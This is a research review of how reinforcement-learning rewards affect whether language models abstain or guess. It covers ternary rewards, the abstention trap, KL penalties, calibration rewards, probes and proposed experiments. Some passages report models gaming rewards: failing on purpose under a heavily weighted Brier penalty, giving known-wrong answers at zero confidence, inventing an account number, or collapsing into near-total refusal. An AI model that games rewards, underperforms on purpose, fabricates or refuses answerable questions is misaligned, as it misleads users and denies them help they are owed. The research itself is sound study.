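Agent work can combine the two causes. An agent that can't find a customer's account number might invent one instead of reporting that it is missing. Every later action that uses the number then depends on a guess, even if the agent carries out each one correctly.

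## Would changing the reward alone bring abstention back?

Changing the reward can bring abstention back in a model that still abstains sometimes and has a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Even then, it isn't guaranteed to work, and some errors remain. The chat models that Wei and colleagues trained with a ternary reward met both conditions. Long training with a binary reward may leave a model that never abstains, and a reward that favors abstaining can make a model decline to answer almost every question.

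### A reply the model never tries

Reinforcement learning only strengthens replies that the model produces during training. If a model never writes "I don't know", rewarding that reply has no effect, however large the reward is.

Gao and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions with a purely binary reward, after which it never abstained. They then switched to a reward that favored abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer. The final model still never abstained, and it answered 44.5% of the questions wrongly. When they applied the binary reward to only half of the questions in the first stage, the final model abstained on 40.6% and answered 16.7% wrongly.

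A ternary reward can reinforce abstention even when abstentions are rare. If a model abstains once in 1,000 samples, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain an abstention. When the other 15 replies in such a group are wrong, a ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +3.87, the same as a binary reward gives a single lucky guess. At o3's abstention rate of 0.6% in the tests by Wei and colleagues, up to 9% of groups of 16 would include an abstention for a ternary reward to reinforce.

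Developers can also supply the missing replies, for instance by listing "I don't know" as a permitted answer in the training prompt or by fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention. However, the fine-tuning can increase wrong answers. In *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B answered 25% of the questions wrongly when it was fine-tuned this way before reinforcement learning, compared with 14% after reinforcement learning alone.

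### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, which they call the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO gives the abstentions in such a group a positive advantage if they earn even slightly more than the wrong answers. The model therefore abstains more before it has had much practice recalling facts. With a ternary reward and batches of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. Every reply then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

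The KARL method makes the reward depend on the question. If any sampled answer in the group is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training applies a binary reward to half the questions to encourage recall, and the second applies the new reward to all of them. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions.

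| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | +2.1 |

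KARL preserved more right answers in both models. But Qwen did better with the plain ternary reward in the last column, which shows what that reward measures. Qwen could answer few of the questions correctly, so much of its abstaining improved its score, even though an abstention rate of 83% looks excessive.

KARL gets more answers partly by allowing guesses that are less likely to be right. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, about 81% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer, and in those groups an abstention scores the same as an error. KARL therefore encourages many guesses that a 50% confidence threshold would rule out.

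CalibraRL adjusts the reward more gradually. An abstention earns between −0.5 and +0.5, and it earns more the likelier it is that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. For example, each abstention earns about +0.48 in a group with one right and seven wrong answers, and about −0.48 in a group with seven right and one wrong. Wrong answers also lose up to half a point more if the model assigned high probability to the words it wrote.

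Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions with retrieved documents. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained with CalibraRL got 40% right and 19% wrong and abstained on 41%, compared with 38%, 23% and 39% under ternary reward. For Llama-3-8B, CalibraRL cut wrong answers from 20% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 42% to 36%, so the model abstained more without improving its net score (right minus wrong answers).

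### Why the original model doesn't pull it back

Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that this penalty may not stop a model from gradually coming to abstain on every question.

They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a switch. The probability of answering, *P*, depends on an internal number *v*. It is 50% when *v* is zero, and approaches zero as *v* falls. For a single question, training changes *v* in proportion to

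*P*(1 − *P*) × [expected score for answering − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v*₀ is the original model's value and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both the effect of the reward and the pull towards the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in 1,000, so both forces become about 250 times weaker.

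The reward for right answers and the KL penalty weaken together because both depend on the replies the model currently produces. A model that hardly ever answers earns few points for right answers. The KL penalty is also averaged over the model's current replies, so answers it has stopped giving barely affect the penalty. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty for total abstention is only about 0.002 to 0.1 points of reward at typical values of *β*. A KL penalty averaged over the original model's replies would continue to push the model back toward answering, but developers normally use the version averaged over current replies.

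A collapse requires more than this shared factor. If every question had its own switch, the model would eventually answer the questions above the threshold and decline the others. In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, a collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that all questions share a switch mechanism with a limited range, so pressure from hard questions lowers *v* for easy ones too. The model must also choose between answering and abstaining during training. If a program applies the threshold afterwards, the problem disappears.

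One simulation uses equal numbers of questions with a 90% and a 20% chance of a right answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Even when the model had a strong signal of which questions were easy, it ended up answering no questions, although the best policy would have answered 47% of them. If a wrong answer loses only one point, answering everything earns 0.1 points per question on average, and the model does not stop answering altogether.

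The training curve would not reveal the problem, because average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like improvement.

### A collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They restricted the first token to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

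A control run traced the collapse to the reward signal on the hard questions. When the researchers removed that signal but kept everything else, including the KL penalty, the model kept answering the easy questions. In the collapsed model, the effects of both the reward and the KL penalty had dropped to almost zero.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy ones. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long. For comparison, one pass through the 19,200 training questions that Gao and colleagues used would take 300 steps at a batch size of 64.

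These tests show that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had no chain of thought to consider whether to answer. Free-form replies such as "I'm not sure, but..." remain untested.

### A penalty that cancels out

GRPO can also change the threshold that the developer intended. Suppose a group contains 15 abstentions and one wrong answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87. It would get the same advantage with a one-point penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows with the penalty. A lone right answer among 15 abstentions gets +3.87. Right and wrong answers then have equal weight, so training favors answering whenever the model is right more than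 half the time.

With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, the model should learn to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. But once it answers a question less than about once per group of sampled responses, the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold drops to 50%. If the model's chance of being right is between 50% and 90%, training discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the model settles near one answer per group on these questions, so the group size determines how often it abstains. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

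To explain the successful runs, Che and colleagues point out that the ternary rewards of Wei and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues already use a penalty of 1, so the division changes nothing. They also suggest that the training questions in those runs, perhaps because the models could consult documents, were easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points.

The second explanation doesn't cover every case. Without documents, both untrained models in Gao and colleagues' experiment gave more wrong answers than right ones on NaturalQuestions, so answering everything would probably have lost points in training too. Yet the ternary-trained models in the table still answered 46% and 17% of the questions, and most of those answers were right. Ordinary models may be flexible enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, which would place them outside the class that the theorem covers.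 The abstention reward of +0.5 that Wei and colleagues tried is equivalent to a penalty of 3, but their model still answered most questions, so the cancellation would rarely have occurred.

### Rewarding honest confidence

To avoid the collapse, Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer during training and also report its confidence. A program can later withhold answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. For this to work, the reward must be highest on average when the model reports its true confidence. A common choice is to subtract the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that reports 80% confidence loses 0.04 points if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

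If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model reports *c*, its expected loss is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero only when the model reports its true chance. A score that is best when the report is honest is called a proper scoring rule. The second part remains even when the report is honest, but it is zero when *p* is zero. A model rewarded only for calibration can therefore avoid all loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

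*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that Qwen2.5-3B solved 95% of the easiest problems in a mathematics dataset after training with a correctness reward, but almost none after training with only the Brier score as the reward.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines one point for a right answer with a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, a method it calls RLCR. A model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² points, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. The expected rewards for honest reports show that the balance between the point and the penalty matters.

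| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With double weight on the Brier score, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns more reward on average by failing on purpose. On questions about documents, some of which the researchers had removed, this reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 63% to 53% at the easy level and from 21% to 10% at the hard level. Accuracy fell to almost zero at every level on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another, so the formula doesn't show whether a model will learn to fail on purpose in training.

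A reward for confidence can also be derived directly from the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold at random after the model reports its confidence *c*, and counts the answer only if *c* is above the threshold. On average, a right answer then earns *c* and a wrong one earns *c* + ln(1 − *c*). At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1.4. This reward favors both honesty and accuracy, but it isn't always easy to train with. On the easiest problems of one mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with it and 53% with a correctness reward.

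Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on similar document questions. RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy as binary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%) and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. The binary-trained model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69. Asking the binary-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before reporting its confidence only reduced its calibration error to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

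These figures don't include abstention rates, because the model always answers. An AUROC of 0.69 is modest, so a strict cutoff would discard many right answers along with the wrong ones. Che and colleagues found a stronger signal in a single run of their 7-billion-parameter model, which would have answered 98% of the easy questions at their threshold. But they measured its confidence with a probe trained on its internal activity, and haven't tested confidence that the model states in words.

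### Full credit for anything that isn't false

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler reward on Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model that rarely abstained even when told it could. Another language model compared each reply with web pages. A reply earned one point if nothing in it contradicted the pages and zero otherwise, so "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer. The method is called Binary RAR, although its reward isn't binary in the sense this report uses.

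| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | about 20% | 71% | about 8% |
| PopQA | Binary RAR | about 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | None | about 49% | 50% | about 1% |
| GPQA | Binary RAR | about 44% | 28% | 28% |

When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate on both tests as it had been before training, so it had become more selective without losing knowledge. This is probably the clearest evidence that a new reward can restore abstention in a reasoning model.

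But the reward alone can't explain the result, because a model that always abstained would earn full marks. Something else had to preserve the correct answers. Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which is smaller when the model keeps a good answer than when it replaces it. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Che and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict their explanation, because a KL penalty can limit how far a model changes early in training even if it can't restore one that has already collapsed.

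The reward also did not remove all the errors. On PopQA, the trained model was still wrong on about 60% of the questions it chose to answer, even though abstaining would have earned full credit every time. It may have needed more training, or been unable to tell that those answers were doubtful.

### What abstention costs on other subjects

Abstention learned on one set of questions often carries over to others, but it becomes less selective. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on NaturalQuestions and then tested it on other question sets. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage answered incorrectly.

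| Test | No training | Ternary | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 81.7 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 64.3 / 33.6 | 53.4 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 26.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 83.7 / 15.8 | 85.5 / 11.5 | 86.1 / 12.6 |

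On NaturalQuestions itself, the ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 44 points and right answers by 4. On BioASQ, the reductions were 40 and 17 points. On ARC-Challenge, the model lost more right answers than wrong ones, so its score would have fallen even under the ternary reward. It still chose which questions to skip better than chance, because 82% of its answers there had been right to begin with, and random abstention would have removed right answers at that rate. KARL lost fewer right answers on every dataset, but it also removed fewer wrong ones on reasoning questions.

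Other rewards show a similar pattern. Binary RAR trained on requests from real chats, and the abstention it taught carried over to short factual and scientific questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it trained on. Its average over six other benchmarks was 0.21, still much better than the binary-trained model's 0.46. CalibraRL also transferred unevenly. A model it trained on TriviaQA gave more right than wrong answers on NaturalQuestions, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA.

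### Abstention on an accuracy leaderboard

How much a developer loses by changing the reward also depends on what competitors do. KARL raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 38.7% to 42.7%, but the same model trained with a binary reward reached 56.3%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the KARL model would trail the binary-reward model by almost 14 points, and the ternary-reward model would trail it by 21.

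Ravikumar argues that better training rewards will therefore remain isolated successes until the main benchmarks stop scoring abstention as zero. The proposed reform would score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately at several thresholds, and report abstention rates and calibration alongside accuracy. Ravikumar calls this necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made their models abstain more through post-training without such a reform.

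Ravikumar would drop the claim that the reform is required, and call it only helpful, if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of questions that can't be answered with the information or tools available. With the training mixture in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a model abstained on 85% of unanswerable word problems, which is fairly close to that threshold but covers only one narrow kind of question. The low error rates of Google's latest models are harder to interpret, because a prominent leaderboard had already begun to penalize wrong answers when those models appeared.

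Developers may also be able to avoid the conflict. Binary RAR didn't reduce accuracy when the prompt required an answer, so a model could guess on a leaderboard that asks for a best guess and still abstain for ordinary users. That wouldn't help on leaderboards that don't ask for one. It may also fail for a model that fell into the abstention trap early, because that model would have missed the recall practice that raised the binary-trained model's accuracy.

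## Which experiments could tell the causes apart?

Even a perfect experiment would not give one fixed percentage per cause, because their effects multiply. The hypothetical model from the bookkeeping example can't answer 60 of its questions. It guesses on 90% of them, and 90% of those guesses are wrong. The table shows how the number of wrong guesses changes if the model learns half the missing facts, becomes half as willing to answer, or both. The table leaves out slips on questions that become answerable.

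| Change | Wrong guesses | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | – |
| Half as many missing facts | 24.3 | 50% |
| Half as willing to answer | 24.3 | 50% |
| Both | about 12.2 | 75% |

Each change alone removes half of the errors, but together they remove three quarters. Whichever change comes first removes 24.3 wrong guesses, and the other then removes only about 12.2. One convention, the Shapley value, averages over the two orders and attributes about 18.2 to each change, but that figure still depends on the choice to halve both. Anyone who claims that grading explains half of hallucination therefore has to specify the comparison (for example, the same model trained with a ternary reward) and whether the other causes have already changed.

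### What each cause predicts

The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that different failures can produce the same wrong answer, and that accuracy alone can't show which repair is needed. Telling the causes apart requires changing something and checking which errors go away. The table lists five interventions and the result to expect from each if one cause produced most of the wrong answers.

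| Intervention | Grading incentive | Knowledge gap | Poor self-knowledge | Errors in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the reward | Wrong answers become abstentions, and few right ones do | The same questions stay unanswerable | Right and wrong answers become abstentions equally often | Slips on answerable questions remain |
| Supply the missing fact | Errors vanish on those questions | Errors vanish on those questions | Errors vanish on those questions | Errors remain |
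| State a penalty for errors | Guessing falls, unless it has become a habit | The same questions stay unanswerable | Abstention rises on right and wrong answers alike | Slips remain |
| Lengthen the chain | More doubts end in a guess | Some hard-to-recall facts come back | Confidence is no better at picking out errors | More slips on answerable questions |
| Read or steer the familiarity signal | The signal marks doubtful questions, but the model answers them | The signal marks questions whose facts are missing | The signal looks the same for right and wrong answers | The signal looks normal until the chain goes wrong |

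Giving the model the relevant fact can distinguish errors in its chain of thought from the other two causes, but it can't distinguish a knowledge gap from a grading incentive, because a model that has the fact no longer needs to guess. Telling the model that wrong answers will be penalized also gives only weak evidence, since a defender of the grading-incentive account can explain the result whether or not the model guesses less.

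The effect of chain length is easy to confuse with the effect of the reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention in its title, but a reward for efficiency changes the model's incentive as well as the length of its chain. Varying the thinking budget of one trained model is a cleaner test because the training reward stays the same.

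### Measuring willingness and discrimination separately

An abstention rate mixes a model's willingness to answer with its ability to tell which questions it should decline. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for similar problems, separates them. Call an abstention a hit if the model should have abstained and a false alarm if it should not have. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

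*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to abstain. As *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) puts it, setting an abstention threshold amounts to choosing *c*. A pure grading incentive should raise *c* and leave *d′* alone, while poor self-knowledge means a low *d′*.

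*AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both on tasks where an AI agent should either act or hold back. The last two columns below are calculated from its scores using the formulas.

| Model | *d′* | *c* | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | about 71% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | about 66% | about 9% |

GPT-5.5 attempted more of the tasks it should have declined because it had become more inclined to act, even though it was better at telling which tasks to decline. Among companies, Anthropic's models were near neutral and Google's were the most inclined to act. These scores describe finished models, so we can't tell from them whether rewards produced the differences, but measuring both discrimination and willingness to act would be useful in each experiment below.

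### Invented people whose facts appear a known number of times

With real facts, researchers can only estimate what a model knows. With invented facts, they can decide it. Nobody appears to have run the following experiment in full:

1. Invent 80,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace and an employer. Divide them into four equal groups whose facts appear 0, 1, 10 or 100 times in the training text, in varied wording.
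2. Pretrain a small model on this text mixed with ordinary text. Fine-tune it briefly on examples that include "I don't know", so that it sometimes gives that reply.
3. Make four copies. Train two with a binary reward and two with a ternary reward, and let one of each pair reason before it answers. Use the same questions and number of updates, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Test all four on people left out of the reinforcement learning, once with abstention allowed and once with a forced guess.

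The questions about people who never appear in the text matter most, because neither copy can learn those birthdays in training and any date it gives is a blind guess. If the binary-reward copy gives more wrong answers to these questions than the ternary-reward copy, it must be because it abstains less often. If both copies guess equally often, that counts against the part of the grading-incentive account that concerns training, although leaderboards could still affect which models developers release.

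The other groups test the rival causes. If the ternary copy declines questions about people it has never seen and people it has seen 100 times equally often, it lacks usable self-knowledge. If errors are equally common in every group, missing facts can't be the main cause. Extra errors with reasoning switched on suggest faulty chains if they concern the people seen 100 times, but if they concern only those never seen, they suggest that reasoning led the model to answer despite its doubt. Because the design varies both knowledge and reward, it also measures how much their effects overlap.

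Researchers have already built parts of this. Miao and Kearns controlled how often each invented biography appeared by drawing biographies from a Pareto distribution, whose shape determines whether most of them repeat or nearly all appear once, but they had no reward stage. Wei and colleagues compared the rewards, but on real facts, and treated a question as beyond the model if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes invented people connected by 39 relations, such as spouse and sibling. A similar network would allow questions that require linking several facts, such as the birthday of someone's spouse.

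*KnowRL* (2025) comes closest to testing the reward in a reasoning model. It changed the reward for abstaining from positive to negative in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, left the other rewards alone, and tested the model at intervals over 250 training steps. With the negative reward, the model still became more cautious at first, apparently because it lost points for wrong answers, but it stayed cautious only when abstaining earned a positive reward. A single test early in training could therefore have missed the effect of the abstention reward.

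The main confound is that reinforcement learning also changes recall. Yang and colleagues tracked facts that their models had failed to produce in any of 128 attempts before training. The average reward on questions about these facts rose steadily in all three model families, so a study that labels such facts as unknown beforehand will misclassify some of them. This problem affects every group except the people who never appear in the text.

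A control used by Bottman and Oblomkov would help tell the causes apart. Alongside ordinary runs, they trained models under a "lottery" that rewarded the honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was the same at first, but improving brought no extra reward. In nine matched pairs whose starting rewards favored bluffing, five of the ordinary runs stayed honest or became honest again, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Changes in skill during training therefore affected what the models learned from the reward.

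In the biography experiment, an extra copy of the model could be trained with its answers rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate for each group of people. If this copy stopped abstaining as quickly as the model trained with the ordinary binary reward, the reward for answering would be enough on its own to explain the change. If it stopped more slowly, better recall must have contributed by causing answers to be rewarded more often.

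The ternary copies could also learn to abstain on almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led search agents to refuse 99.9% of the time when reinforcement learning started from scratch.

### The same probe at every checkpoint

For factual recall, researchers have not settled whether binary reward destroys a model's internal signal of which questions it can answer or only stops that signal from affecting whether the model abstains. Testing a model only before and after training can miss the order in which changes happen. In a better test, researchers would sample 16 answers from a reasoning model to each of several thousand factual questions and fit a probe that predicts from the model's activations which questions it can answer. They would then train the model with a binary reward and save it every 20 steps. At each checkpoint,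 they would apply the original probe unchanged, fit a new one, and measure how often the model abstains.

| Original probe | New probe | If abstention has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model ignores the signal |
| Fails | Works | The model represents the signal differently |
| Fails | Fails | The signal has faded |

If both probes still worked long after the model had stopped abstaining, fading self-knowledge could not have caused the change, which would count against poor self-knowledge as the explanation. If both probes failed before the model stopped abstaining, defenders of the grading-incentive account would have to show that binary reward caused the self-knowledge to fade.

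Bottman and Oblomkov's test with an unchanged probe supports the first row, but it covered only the final models, on a logic task. The probe classified 91–99.6% of cases correctly in the models that ended up honest, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered.

At least one model, OLMo 3, is a contrary case. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well base and post-trained models from six families judged whether statements were true. For statements about diverse facts, post-training changed the answers only slightly in the other families, but in OLMo 3 *d′* fell from 1.61 to 1.34 for the answers and from 1.89 to 1.64 for the probes. The declines are almost equal, as they would be if the signal itself had weakened. But judging a statement isn't the same as assessing one's own recall, and comparing the base and final models can't show which stage of post-training caused the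 loss.

The labels are a confound here too, because training changes which questions the model can answer. An unchanged probe may look worse only because its labels are out of date. Researchers would have to resample the model's answers at each checkpoint and report results for both the old and new labels.

### Does the model use the signal?

Steering is meant to test whether a model uses a signal that a probe has found, but the result can be misleading whether steering succeeds or fails.

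Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a probe could perfectly separate real from invented names in a small Gemma model. Yet when they pushed the activations along one direction that carried this distinction, the model refused less and fabricated more. A failed steering test therefore doesn't prove that the signal is missing. The direction that best detected invented names was nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals. The angle was the same before and after instruction tuning, so post-training evidently did not separate the two directions. Galeone and colleagues warn, however, that the angle doesn't predict how well steering works.

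Che and Li (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They re-examined the "unknown name" component that Ferrando and colleagues had used to make a Gemma model abstain. Steering worked only when it pushed the component far beyond its normal range. When Che and Li copied the component's natural value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, this reproduced only a small part of the usual difference in abstention. The component can therefore control abstention when steered without being its main cause in normal use.

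Their method could test the grading incentive more sharply, though nobody seems to have tried this. The test would copy the same natural value of the signal into models trained with binary and ternary rewards. If the ternary-trained model then abstains more than the binary-trained one, the reward has changed how the model uses the signal. If both respond alike but the signal has different values on the original questions, the reward has changed the signal itself.

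*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model leans toward answering or abstaining before it writes anything. The measure is the score of the most likely first word of an answer minus the score of the most likely first word of an abstention. Across ten models and three sets of questions, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

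Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components. The components that favor answering act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstention components up to a thousandfold hardly reduced the wrong decisions to answer. This fits a model that has a signal to abstain but fails to act on it, but the researchers didn't vary the reward. Repeating the study on copies of the same model trained with either binary or ternary rewards would show whether binary reward strengthens the components for answering or weakens those for abstaining.

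### Planting or repairing one error

Researchers can measure how much damage errors in the chain do by changing a single step and letting the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open reasoning models. They took each model's own correct chains, inserted an error or distraction at one of five points, and sampled eight continuations. Most models recovered nearly every time, though less reliably from early changes, and their chains sometimes became more than three times as long. The experiment used only problems that all nine models had solved, so recovery is probably worse on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

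Other studies found more damage. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), changing a number in the first step substantially reduced the accuracy of reasoning models, but that number was the answer itself. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that late errors reduced accuracy most. A wrong number in the last of four steps cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. However, Qwen2.5-7B isn't a reasoning model, and an error in the last step leaves it no later step in which to correct it.

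All of this concerns errors that researchers wrote, mainly in mathematics, science or logic. Repairing the model's own errors on factual questions would say more about hallucination. A proposed version starts with questions that need several facts and collects chains that end in a wrong answer. A checker then finds the first false step that the model never corrects, a criterion that *InT* (2026) uses for mathematical solutions. From that point, the model continues several times from each of three versions:

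- the original false step
- the same false claim in different words
- a true replacement

If the model reached the right answer in 15% of continuations from either false version and in 60% from the true one, the false step would account for 45 percentage points of the failures. If the true version did no better than the false ones, errors in the chain could not be the main cause on those questions. The reworded version controls for style. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a correct chain lowered accuracy because it removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait", that help models catch mistakes.

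The main confound is that a repair can supply a fact the model lacked. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) checks for this in mathematics by turning the false sentence into a separate question. If the model answers correctly, it had the fact but made a reasoning error. If it answers incorrectly, the error counts as a knowledge gap, even though it appeared in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

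### Teaching abstention in mathematics and testing it on facts

If binary reward creates a general habit of guessing, training a model to abstain in one subject should make it guess less in others. Shi and colleagues tested part of this by making 10% of their mathematics training problems unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 94% of the SelfAware questions, which have no known answer, compared with 1% when it was trained without the unanswerable problems. The figures were 70% and 1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 35% and 16% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

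A fuller test needs some factual questions that nobody can answer, some that this model can't answer, and some that it can. The invented people would supply the last two kinds. If the model abstained more often about people it has never seen, but not about those it has seen 100 times, training would have restored a habit of abstaining that the model can apply selectively. If abstention rose equally for both groups, the model would only have learned to say "I don't know" more often.

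Shi and colleagues invited the model to reply "I don't know" in all their prompts, which may have helped the habit of abstaining spread. A comparison model in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) learned from 23,056 unanswerable and 56,780 answerable problems without that invitation. It still abstained often after further reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on answerable questions suffered. Faulty training problems could also cause too much abstaining. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of problems that o3-mini had rewritten to be unanswerable and found that only 87% of the rewrites were correct. One safeguard, used in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), is to check whether the model also gives the right reason for abstaining.

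The hardest confound to remove is that spotting a missing condition differs from noticing a missing memory. *Knowing When Not to Answer* provides a way to look for a shared signal, by fitting a probe in one subject and applying it unchanged in another. If the probe carried over from mathematics to facts but abstention did not, the model would have a common signal but separate learned responses to it. If neither carried over, failure to abstain on facts would be little evidence against the grading-incentive account, because the training would have taught a different skill.
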